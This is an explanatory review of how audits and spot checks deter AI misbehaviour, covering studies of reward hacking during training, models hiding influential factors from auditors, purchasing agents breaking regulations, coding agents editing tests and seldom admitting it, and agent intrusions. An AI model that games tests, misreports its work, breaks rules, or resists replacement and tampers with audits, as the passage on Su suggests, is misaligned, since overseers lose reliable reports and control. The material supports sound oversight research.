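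The condition holds if passes in low-pass groups are at least as likely to be hacks as passes elsewhere. The formula for v(k) also assumes that the passes in a group are either all hacks or all correct. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 per cent of audits in low-pass groups found a hack, compared with 44 to 46 per cent when Li and colleagues chose groups at random.

These results show the share of responses on the LeetCode tasks that were hacks in the last ten steps. The ranges cover three runs.

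| Passing responses audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third, single responses chosen at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third, whole groups chosen at random | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third, groups with the fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0–0.2% |
| All | 0.5 | 1–21% |
| All | −2.5 | 0% |

Auditing the low-pass groups first also took about half as many audits as choosing groups at random, because the budget was a share of the responses that passed, and fewer passed once hacking had disappeared. The reduction in hacking carried over to new problems, where the models hacked 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49 to 62 per cent after random group audits.

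The formula for the audit rate explains why the random audits failed. Compared with an honest failure, a hack gained 3 if it escaped and lost 3 if an audit caught it, so random audits had to cover at least half of the passing responses to remove the incentive to hack, but they covered only a third. The formula also explains the uneven results when Li and colleagues audited everything but gave caught hacks the failure reward. A hack then earned the same reward as an honest failure, so the updates did not consistently encourage or discourage hacking.

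Targeted auditing also needs a minimum audit rate. Li and colleagues started with the groups with low pass rates and found that auditing a fifth of the passing responses was enough. When they audited only a tenth, hacks still made up 40 and 45 per cent of responses at the end of two runs.

### Why a bigger penalty may not help

A developer with few audits might try a harsher penalty instead, as Becker would suggest. But dividing by the group's standard deviation caps the penalty's effect, much as limited liability caps a fine, even though a language model has no wealth to run out of. One extremely low reward also increases the standard deviation, so the adjusted score in a group of K can never fall below −(K − 1)/√K. In a group of 16, this limit is −3.75, however large the penalty.

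If all the passes in an audited group are hacks, any penalty below the failure reward produces practically the same update. Li and colleagues tried a penalty of −11.5 on the LeetCode tasks while auditing 40 per cent of groups at random. Calculated from the unadjusted rewards, a rate of 20 per cent should have been enough, but hacking persisted in both runs. Because the penalty's effect was capped, making it harsher had not brought the required rate much below one half. Auditing single responses at the same rate and penalty worked better, though in one of two runs about 14 per cent of responses were still hacks at the end.

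A harsh penalty on one response can also raise the scores of uncaught hacks in the same group. Li and colleagues work through a Countdown-Code group of four hacks and four failures, in which an audit catches one hack and gives it a reward of about −5.9. After the division, the caught hack scores −2.42, the three uncaught hacks score +0.59 each and the failures score +0.17 each. The update therefore reinforces the uncaught hacks more than the honest failures, just as one large penalty benefited the uncaught bad responses in the earlier example.

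Without the division, random audits work if the penalty is large enough. On Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues audited 28 per cent of the passing responses at random and increased the penalty so that the average update matched that of a full audit. Hacking fell below 1 per cent, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than when they audited low-pass groups first with the mild penalty. When they corrected whole groups at random, accuracy was 8 to 11.5 points lower than with the low-pass-first method.

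A full audit did about as well as auditing the low-pass groups but needed more than three times as many audits. The random methods were designed to produce the same average update as the full audit, so Li and colleagues conclude that their worse results came from the randomness of the updates and the way the audits were allocated. In one run, auditing low-pass groups more often made the group correction less random and removed most of the gap.

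Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a similar warning about training on automatic checks. They find that a developer need not audit every response as long as the correction remains strong enough throughout training. A small random sample of audits gives a correction in the right direction on average, but the correction is reliable only if the developer keeps its variance under control. Li and colleagues also tried an adapted version of the method Moya and colleagues propose, which leaves the existing reward in place and adds a separate correction that does not oppose it. Hacking rose to 65 per cent, but this was a single run, and the original method's guarantees do not cover the adaptation.

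Whether training initially pushed the model towards or away from hacks correctly predicted whether hacking would disappear in 33 of 39 runs. The strength of that push was a poor predictor, because a more refined rule that pushed harder against hacks ended up with more hacking. The models had 3 and 4 billion parameters, the runs were short, and the experiments assumed that the stricter checks were always right. If those checks missed some hacks, the same penalties would push the model towards the hacks they missed.

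### Training the auditor as well

A fixed program carried out the audits in these experiments. Agarwal and colleagues instead trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, against each other. One copy, the solver, writes code for a problem or declines to answer. The other, the auditor, writes a test that it expects the code to fail, or raises no objection. A developer might want a trained auditor because a solver can learn the weaknesses of a fixed one.

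Training also changes how often the auditor objects. Suppose each objection reduces the auditor's reward by 0.1, then adds 1 if the code is wrong or subtracts another 1 if it is right. If the auditor cannot tell right code from wrong, objecting earns a positive reward on average only while less than 45 per cent of the code is right. Once the solver does better than that, updates make the auditor object less often. Bad answers then reduce the solver's expected reward by less, and updates can make them more common again.

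With fixed rewards, the two models therefore have no stable state in which the solver is reliable and the auditor rarely objects. The only equilibrium is a mix of strategies like the one in the inspection game, and gradual training may circle around it without settling. So Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards during training. After each round, a controller measures how well the pair performs on separate problems and chooses the next round's rewards from eight preset tables.

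They saw the predicted failure when they kept one plausible table throughout training. The solver improved, and partway through, the auditor was silent on 99.7 per cent of the code it saw. That table gave the auditor a small reward for silence when the code was right and no penalty for silence when it was wrong, so a better fixed table might have avoided some of the failure.

Agarwal and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the share of test problems on which the solver gave a wrong answer. With changing rewards, this rate fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent, which is 52 per cent lower than the 59.8 per cent reached by the best of the main alternatives. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.8 per cent, 32 per cent lower than the 84 per cent for a pair trained on simple fixed rewards.

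Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. The solver usually declined problems it would have got wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, 99 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 85 per cent when they forced it to answer every problem in the benchmark. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems than the model trained on simple fixed rewards, and by the researchers' own scoring of outcomes it did worse on the benchmark than the original model. A low hallucination rate is also easy to achieve without an auditor. A solver trained alone, with a small reward for declining, gave wrong answers only 1 per cent of the time because it declined 97.5 per cent of the problems.

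It is also unclear whether the controller's choices mattered. Over 80 rounds it used each of the eight tables between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of the tables' values were almost equal. Picking tables at random would have produced a similar mix. Each method had only one training run, so the result is some evidence for varying the rewards but very little for the controller's way of choosing them.

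### When targeting beats random audits

Wang and colleagues found that random and targeted audits gained about the same per audit, while Li and colleagues found that targeted audits succeeded where random ones failed. The size of the penalty partly explains the difference. Li and colleagues compared the two with a mild penalty and a budget too small for random audits to deter hacking. When they made the penalty large enough, random audits also suppressed hacking, but the noisier updates reduced accuracy. Good targeting therefore lets a developer with few audits use a mild penalty.

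The features that triggered the audits also differed in quality. Disagreement between two proxies is a rough sign of a bad response, and it drifted as the model changed. The developer can tell from the number of passes in a group how strongly the next update will favour a hack that escapes detection, which is the effect the audit has to counteract.

A model could exploit even this rule. If hacking becomes so common that most responses to a prompt are hacks, the group has many passes and is audited last. Something like this happened when Li and colleagues gave caught hacks only the failure reward. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16 rose from about half to more than 80 per cent, and the low-pass groups then contained no more hacks than groups chosen at random. With the reflected penalty, hacking collapsed before it spread that far.

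Agarwal and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of audit but have not tested this. A trained auditor would flag suspicious answers, and a more trusted judge would review all of those plus a random sample of the rest. The random draw would come after the solver and the auditor had finished, so neither could anticipate it. The auditor could then no longer hide the solver's mistakes by staying silent, and the developer could penalise both models for a mistake that the sample exposed. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, which checked the auditors as well as the plants. But a very small sample would make penalties rare and noisy, which is the problem that Wang and colleagues found at an audit rate of 2 per cent.

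## Experiments that tell language models they may be audited

Most companies that use a language model cannot audit it during training, but they can tell it in the prompt that someone may check its work and what will happen if they find a fault. Models often change their behavior in response, though not always in the direction the deterrence formula predicts.

### Audits that reward leaving things out

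*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model's report determines which parts of it are checked. The model answers a question and rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input, or factor, affected its answer. To audit a factor, the verifier changes it three times and measures the share of those changes that alter the answer. The model's penalty is the squared difference between its rating and that share, and there is no penalty for factors that aren't audited.

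Auditing only the factors that a model calls important rewards it for rating everything at 0, since it then escapes all audits and loses nothing. An audit can only lower the model's score, because even an honest rating usually differs a little from a measurement based on three tries.

Suppose there are five factors, only one matters, and changing it alters the answer half the time. The verifier can audit one factor. The model's average loss is then as follows:

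| How the verifier chooses | Model rates the factor honestly at 0.5 | Model rates everything at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 0.083 | 0 |
| At random | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| 10% at random, the rest in proportion | 0.077 | 0.007 |

Random audits make honesty the better choice because the model cannot avoid them by saying less. Proportional audits check the wrong reports, because the verifier ignores the low ratings that a model could use to hide something, whereas a lender audits low reports.

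Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for a simulated agent on 4,000 cases, using influences they had measured in real models. Under proportional audits, the agent rated 63.1 per cent of factors truthfully and wrongly rated the other 36.9 per cent at 0. When they added a bonus for each audited factor that the agent had called important, it inflated its ratings of 63.1 per cent of factors, none of which had any effect. Because the two percentages match, the agent was probably truthful under proportional audits only about factors that had no effect. When audits were chosen without regard to the ratings, every rating was truthful. When 10 per cent of audits were chosen that way, about 98 per cent of ratings were truthful.

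In the example above, however, a 10 per cent share is far too small. If one of m factors matters, it changes the answer with probability z, and each audit makes n tries, then honesty beats rating everything at 0 only when the random share is above

m(1 − z)/[m(1 − z) + nz].

That is 62.5 per cent in the example. It falls to zero when z is 1, because the measurement then never varies and an honest rating brings no loss. The 98 per cent figure therefore suggests that most of the influential factors in these tests changed the answer every time. For factors with a less reliable effect, a verifier should choose many more audits at random. In the example, a 10 per cent share would be enough only if she made more than 45 tries per audit.

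All these percentages come from the simulated agent. Zhang and colleagues also gave five real models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, a menu of possible reports and told them to maximise their expected reward. When the menu stated the reward for each report, the models switched "almost deterministically" from hiding everything under proportional audits to telling the truth under independent ones. This mostly shows that a model can pick the largest number from a list when told to. The models chose the truthful report much less often when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the audit rule.

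Proportional audits also led to more hiding in repeated games where the models saw their earlier scores, although Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction. Choosing some audits at random requires no extra audits, so it makes sense even if current models rarely work out how to exploit a policy that chooses none at random.

### Fines that make a rule look optional

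In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation. The cheapest supplier with the relevant certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so ignoring the rule saved $2,400.

Some prompts also described the enforcement. In the weakest version, an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. In the strongest, an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. A company that is caught keeps its saving, so a fine of $2,400 deters it only if an audit is certain. But even this fine raises the expected cost of breaking the rule, so a company that considers only costs should never comply less because of it.

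Several models did comply less. These are the shares of runs in which five of the twelve chose a certified supplier:

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study in which parents came late more often after day-care centres introduced a fine for late pickups, as if the fine were a price. They write that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models, but their results are more mixed. When the prompt stated the rule as a command, five of the twelve models always complied despite the small fine, and compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points in only three.

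The effect was more common with a neutral wording, which said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. With this wording, adding the small fine reduced compliance from 93 to 40 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and from 60 to 8 per cent for Grok. Every prompt that mentioned the fine also said that an audit was unlikely, so the models may have reacted to weak enforcement rather than to the fine.

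Other information in the prompt had effects at least as large. Telling Grok that another company had been fined raised its compliance under weak enforcement from 8 to 92 per cent. Adding an urgent deadline to the neutral wording and the small fine reduced every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so differences of 10 points mean little, but these differences are much larger. A company that wants a model to follow a rule should state it as a command and leave out the size of a small fine.

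### Punishment among models and among people

In a public-goods game, each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pool. The pool grows and is then split equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by contributing nothing. Some versions let players pay to punish each other.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a game of 15 rounds. Players could join a group that allowed sanctions, where they could spend one token to reward another player by 1 or punish them by 3. People in an earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model in the study rewarded more than it punished, with between 0 and 0.88 punishments for every reward.

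Models that punished more did not cooperate more. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about the same as people, and hardly ever punished. OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting had the highest punishment ratio, but it contributed at most a quarter of its tokens in 30 per cent of its decisions. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared small Qwen 2.5 models with human data from a similar game. The option to punish increased cooperation among people but had no effect among the models, which directed their punishments at players who had contributed.

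Teo also tested whether the models reacted to the end of the game, when they have no future payoffs left to lose. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt announced the last round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Teo concludes that the models respond to the type of game without reasoning about each round, though he notes that other researchers have seen larger models defect in the last round.

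### Threats to end the relationship

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, models a personal assistant that keeps its memory and account for months and can lose them if it performs badly. The principal pays a bonus for each success that she verifies. Let u_H be the agent's average gain per period when it works hard and u_L its gain when it doesn't. Su concludes that the agent works hard if it values the next period's gain, relative to this period's, at no less than

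(u_L − u_H)/u_L.

Suppose the bonus is 10 and the principal verifies half of all outcomes. Hard work costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent. Then u_L is 2.5, u_H is 2, and the threshold is 0.2. If the principal verifies 60 per cent of outcomes, the threshold falls to 0.07. Verifying more outcomes therefore lets her rely less on the agent's interest in keeping its position.

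But the formula assumes that an agent that slacks always loses its position and one that works hard never does. In Su's model a verified failure triggers the loss, and hard-working agents fail too. Allowing for this raises the thresholds in the example to 0.67 and 0.29, so the agent has to care much more about its future than Su's formula implies. (Liu's formula for restricting an AI agent's access has a similar flaw.)

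In Su's simulation, tenure made almost no difference, because the bonuses were already large enough to make hard work worthwhile. Removing verification lowered the principal's net gain by 8.7 per cent. The simulated agent was designed to respond to incentives, so these figures cannot show whether a real model would.

Su told real models that their "bonus and continued employment" depended on success, but this had no detectable effect. The smaller model solved 90 per cent of 60 tasks with a neutral prompt and 87 per cent with the threat. However, three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the model solved nearly all of them with either prompt. Only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement, and the model's success rate on those fell from 60 to 53 per cent with the threat. Su raised that rate to 100 per cent by sending the scheduling tasks to a stronger model and allowing a retry,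 but that replaces the agent instead of motivating it.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models a better opportunity to cheat. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. The prompt told the agent to follow the specification and not to change the test file, and said that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. An agent cheated if it edited the test file or wrote code to satisfy the faulty test. In half the runs, a note said that a human auditor would review every file change.

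| Model | Cheated without the auditor note | Cheated with the note | Cheating runs clearly explained to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | – |

The note clearly worked only on GPT-5.6 and Kimi. In Ozer and Nti's preregistered test, which excluded Kimi and Gemini, the overall effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses.

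The note told agents that a review was certain but did not threaten a penalty, and some agents seem to have expected the reviewer to approve. Qwen's reasoning mentioned detection in 62 per cent of its cheating runs with the note and 17 per cent without it, but the model cheated just as often with the note as without it. In one run it reasoned that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary".

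A threat of shutdown also made almost no difference. The three registered models that cheated did so in 67 per cent of runs with the threat and 68 per cent without any pressure. But Ozer and Nti used the threat as pressure to complete the task, not as a penalty for cheating, so an agent that feared shutdown had, if anything, more reason to make the tests pass.

A clearer instruction worked far better than either. When Ozer and Nti told the agent that the specification took priority and that it should report any conflict, no model cheated in 280 runs. Without this guidance, the five models that cheated did so in 88 per cent of comparable runs. Much of the original cheating was therefore a response to conflicting orders, and a principal should remove such conflicts before paying for audits.

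### Whether a model's own report can replace an audit

If models reliably admitted their shortcuts, the principal would need few audits. In the registered runs, the agents clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 cheating episodes (27 per cent), or 142 of 467 (30 per cent) when Kimi and Gemini are included. Yet the agents' reasoning recognised the conflict in 97 per cent of these episodes. Many reports truthfully said that all tests passed, but not how. One of the two language models that judged the reports, GPT-5.6, was also among the models that had cheated, and no human checked the judgements.

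Even incomplete admissions are useful. Suppose the agent in the running example spoils 100 of 1,000 tasks and admits to 27 of them. The principal can reject those 27 without an audit and save 1,350, or 1.35 per task. But 73 of the other 973 outputs are bad, so when the agent doesn't admit to spoiling a task, the principal lowers her estimate of the error rate only from 10 to 7.5 per cent.

The agents in the experiment also faced no penalty for their admissions. Admissions might become rarer if they led to rejection or a lower reward, which is why Kaplow and Shavell's scheme offers leniency. In March 2026 OpenAI described its work on training agents to report their own misconduct.

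Okamoto and colleagues found much more openness. In 96 per cent of 6,743 violations, the purchasing assistant mentioned the rule it was breaking. But when nobody was pressing it to break the rule, it failed to mention the rule in 7 to 27 per cent of violations, depending on the model. It also sometimes mentioned a rule without admitting the violation, as when it named the regulation and then recommended an uncertified supplier without pointing out the conflict.

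Models can also be wrong about themselves when they have no reason to hide anything. Zhang and colleagues scored ordinary explanations, with no reward at stake, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The five models averaged 0.97 on mathematics problems, 0.71 on questions about social bias and 0.46 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Rating every factor at 0.5 would guarantee at least 0.75, which is higher than the models' averages on the last two sets.

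In one case, a model said that John rather than Helen was good at mathematics. It had rated gender's influence on its answer at 0, but the answer changed when Zhang and colleagues changed the gender in the question. Another model named one paragraph as the source of its answer, although changing any of the ten paragraphs changed the answer. The second error looks more like confusion than concealment, but a principal who sees only the model's report cannot tell the two apart.

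A model's statements about what it would do are no safer a guide. GPT-5.6 rejected the shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas and then cheated in 86 per cent of the programming runs. Models' reports of what they had done were much more accurate in Su's experiment, where the share of tasks they claimed to have solved was never more than 2 percentage points above the true share. But those tasks were short and a program could check the answers, so they are the ones for which the principal least needs the model's report.

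### What a stated penalty can show

The models in these experiments had no money to lose and did not lose their jobs. In the purchasing experiment, the company would have paid the fine, so a model that ignored the rule may have been weighing the company's costs as it thought a helpful assistant should. A principal therefore cannot use these experiments to estimate L, the agent's loss if caught, and calculate an audit rate from it.

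According to Su's argument about incentives, a sentence that changes neither an agent's options nor its payoffs can affect a calculating agent only by changing its beliefs. A model without memory of earlier conversations can't learn that a threat is empty, so a prompt that works may keep working for a long time, though it may stop when the developer releases a new version. A company that relies on such a prompt should retest it whenever the model changes.

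A threat that worked could cause another problem. Su points out that an agent that values its continued operation has a reason to protect it, possibly by resisting replacement or tampering with the audits.

To test deterrence itself, researchers would have to keep the wording fixed and vary what actually happens after a failed audit, using models that remember earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues' repeated games come closest, but models could lose only points in them.

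## Spot-checking AI output in use

A company can't rely on a warning in a prompt to keep a model's work honest, so it has to check some of the output. The simplest policy is to have a person check all of it, as many software companies used to do with code.

### Why people cannot review everything

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for approval. By April 2026 the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

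The company coped mostly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Human reviewers commented on about 21 per cent of pull requests, down from 39 per cent, and approved about half without comment throughout the period. Because volume also grew, these figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review.

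Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects. Reversals also depend on somebody noticing a fault, which is less likely when fewer people read the code.

People may also review less carefully when they have more to approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep giving an agent permission stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite earlier research which found that experienced developers assume an agent's code is correct if it passes its tests. Reviewers may also lose skill. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate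 Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code.

Careful review may take too long to be worthwhile. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the effort of checking, more than the frequency of errors, limits where regulated firms can use AI. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, the AI can draft it without using any human time, and the person has to redo one draft in ten. If checking takes 10 minutes, the average task takes 10 + 6 = 16 minutes of human time. If checking takes 55 minutes, the average rises to 61, so the company would save time by not using the AI. Checking is usually quick when the AI extracts fields from a form, but it often takes nearly as long as the task itself when the work depends on judgement.

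Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. In their model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the work can fall only so far because verification takes human time. Firms then have a reason to use unverified output, because they keep the gains and other people bear part of the risk.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose customers bear 40 of the 50 lost on each bad output. If the principal accepts everything, she gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 per task, although the total value is still 4. An agent with 5 to lose stops cutting corners if she audits two thirds of its tasks, which would raise the total value to 6. But she would then get 6 instead of 8, so she prefers not to audit. If she had to pay for the customers' losses, she would prefer to audit. Catalini and colleagues recommend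 liability rules for this reason, but their paper is theoretical and does not measure how common the problem is.

### What a random sample can find

A spot check costs much less than full review, but it can miss rare faults completely. If a share q of outputs is bad and the principal checks n of them at random, the chance that she finds at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

This assumes that the checks are accurate and that faults occur independently.

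| Share of outputs that are bad | 30 checks | 200 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |

If a user finds no faults in 200 checks, she can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 1.5 per cent. At any higher rate, she would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so it is about 10 per cent after 30 clean checks and 0.3 per cent after 1,000.

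When a sample is a small part of the total output, its precision hardly depends on the size of that total. A sample of 200 can be used to estimate the share of bad outputs almost as precisely among two million outputs as among 20,000. Spot checks therefore suit a system whose output is growing quickly, if the principal cares about the share of bad outputs. If she cares about their number, the same share does more harm as the volume grows.

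Weak checks reduce what she can learn. Suppose a check catches only 60 per cent of bad outputs. If 1 per cent of outputs are bad, the chance that 200 checks find at least one falls from 87 to 70 per cent. If all 200 checks find nothing, the upper limit on the fault rate is 2.5 per cent instead of 1.5.

False alarms can be a bigger problem. If 5 per cent of good outputs fail the check, the reviewer should expect 10 failures in a sample of 200 even when every output is good. If 1 per cent of outputs are bad, she should expect about 11, so she can learn almost nothing from the number of failures. She needs to check every failed output again, more carefully.

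Agents can also behave differently each time they do the same task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports on repeated runs of office tasks, which were checked for damage such as unwanted changes to records. One task counted as a pass in all 32 runs, yet the agent did damage in four of them. An auditor who ran it once would most likely have seen nothing wrong. Many other tasks showed no damage in 8 or 16 runs, but the study's confidence intervals allow for damage rates of up to 37 per cent after 8 clean runs and 21 per cent after 16.

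### When to withdraw the agent

In the running example, the principal should dismiss the agent if more than one output in six is bad. A single bad output is therefore a poor reason for dismissal, unless it is evidence of something much worse than ordinary carelessness.

In the first section, knowing whether the agent spoiled 5 per cent of its tasks (an 80 per cent chance) or 30 per cent was worth 1.6 a task to her. If she checked the first 30 outputs and dismissed the agent when five or more were bad, she would keep the better kind of agent 98 per cent of the time and dismiss the worse kind 97 per cent of the time. The checks would cost 180 and be worth about 1.46 for each later task, or about 1,420 over the remaining 970 tasks of a thousand.

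She could spend far more if the agent's true error rate were close to the threshold. Telling a rate of 15 per cent from one of 18 per cent takes about 1,650 checks, if she accepts a 5 per cent chance of error either way. At 6 each, those checks would cost almost 10,000. But an agent with the lower rate earns her 1 per task, and one with the higher rate loses her 0.8. Over a thousand tasks, the wrong choice would cost her about 1,000 at most, so she should accept the risk of making it.

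The same figures could describe a single AI system that spoils 5 per cent of one kind of task and 30 per cent of another. If the second kind makes up a fifth of the work, the overall error rate is 10 per cent, and she would keep the system if she sampled all the tasks together. She does better by sampling each kind separately and withdrawing the system only from the second, which raises her average payoff from 4 to 5.6 per task, before the cost of the checks.

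A sample is evidence only about the system that produced it. When the developer releases a new version, or the company gives the system new tools, the old clean record is much weaker evidence about future work. The principal should then sample again, as she would with a new employee.

### Stakes, suspicion and a random minimum

The principal should consider the cost of a fault when choosing which outputs to check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs would each cost 5,000 if bad, the rest would each cost 50, and 1 per cent of both kinds are bad. Checking an expensive output saves 50 on average and costs 6, while checking an ordinary one saves only 0.5. A random sample of 300 would include about three expensive outputs, and checking those would save about 150. If she instead checked all 100 expensive outputs and a random 200 of the others, she would save about 5,000.

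To do this, she has to recognise which outputs could do serious damage if wrong before she accepts them. A company can flag payments above a certain size or changes to a security system, but a mistaken assumption deep inside a report is harder to spot.

She can also check outputs that look suspicious. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies a system that gives each decision a confidence score, which might come from the model itself or from a separate AI checker. The auditor wants to keep the errors that escape review below a set level with as few reviews as possible. She finds out whether a decision was wrong only by reviewing it, so if she never reviewed high-confidence decisions, she would never learn that some of them were wrong.

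The remedy is to give every output some minimum chance of being checked at random, including those that look fine. Suppose a filter flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. The principal checks all of those and a random tenth of the other 900, and finds 20 bad outputs in the first group and 2 in the second. Since she checked only a tenth of the second group, she estimates that it contains about 20 bad outputs, which makes 40 in total, or 4 per cent. By that estimate, she would have missed about half of the bad outputs if she had checked only the flagged ones. The estimate is rough, since finding 2 bad outputs in 90 checks is consistent with about 2 to 70 among the 900 unflagged outputs.

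Bodkin and colleagues suggest a similar mix for AI companies, which increasingly let AI write the code for new AI systems. Their auditors check whether the people responsible understand the work by questioning them in a meeting where they can't use AI to answer. The auditors choose some projects because of warning signs and others at random, and they may not drop a project chosen at random. If a quarter of projects would fail the audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, the chance is 58 per cent, so warning signs become more important.

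A failed audit would automatically pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team could explain that work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything. An event would trigger the right to stop, as a borrower's default triggers a lender's rights, so managers wouldn't have to decide under pressure whether to use it. The company's leaders would still have to enforce the pause. Bodkin and colleagues also want audits to have no effect on performance reviews, which would give staff less reason to hide what they don't know. The proposal is untested, so nobody knows how often teams would fail or how much the pauses would cost.

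### Harm that a later check cannot undo

In the running example, an audit saves 50 because the principal can still reject the bad output. If the agent has already sent the payment or deleted the records, an audit saves nothing on that task. Auditing can still deter the agent or help the principal decide whether to keep it, but these benefits are small if one mistake can cost more than all the agent's good work earns.

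Suppose one action in 10,000 is a mistake that costs 100,000 and cannot be reversed. The average loss is then 10 per action, as much as a good task earns. A sample of 200 actions has only a 2 per cent chance of including such a mistake, and the check would come too late to prevent the loss. If all these mistakes occur among the 1 per cent of actions that move money or delete data, the principal can require approval before each of those actions. At 6 per check, this adds 0.06 to the average cost of an action.

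Mitchell and colleagues argue that people must be able to intervene while an agent is working, because its mistakes can be serious or irreversible and nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand. But an approval step works only if the person stays alert, which is more likely if they are asked to approve 1 per cent of actions than all of them. The company can also remove the agent's ability to take the most dangerous actions, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

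OpenAI could stop its own agents at any time, but in two incidents in 2026 this did not help until it knew which agents to stop. It could contain the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, only after it had traced the attack to them. It learned in August of a June intrusion into an Australian government portal. A check that finds a problem two months later may still prevent the next one.

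These cases do not show how often such incidents happen, because they include only the ones somebody discovered. Nobody has counted the attacks that went unnoticed or the runs in which agents behaved well. The cases also do not show whether spot checks would have caught the agents sooner. If an attack occurs in one run in 10,000, a random sample of 200 runs has about a 2% chance of including one. An automatic alarm that checks every run for a few dangerous signs, such as a connection to an outside system, would have a better chance of catching it. The cases provide little evidence about deterrence, because they do not compare agents that expected an audit with agents that did not.

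Bodkin and colleagues point out that recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models the companies had not released to the public. Checks that begin only when a product goes on sale would have come too late for these incidents.

### AI reviewers as cheap auditors

If an audit cost 0.1 instead of 6, checking an output would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault was above 0.2 per cent. An AI reviewer can cost that little, so the company in He and colleagues' study had good reason to run one on most pull requests. The reviewer's value depends on how many faults it catches and how much good work it rejects.

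Some AI reviewers do very little checking. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on scientific papers containing 145 planted errors, and both caught only a small fraction. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. Both models are now old, but a user can add such a sentence to any model's instructions with almost no effort.

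A newer model could check carefully but often didn't. In 540 sessions for *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI drafts and could look up figures to verify them. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. But when the prompt stated the costs of checking and of missing an error, almost every review checked either nothing or everything. The model switched from one to the other near the point where checking broke even, much like a factory manager following the all-or-none rule.

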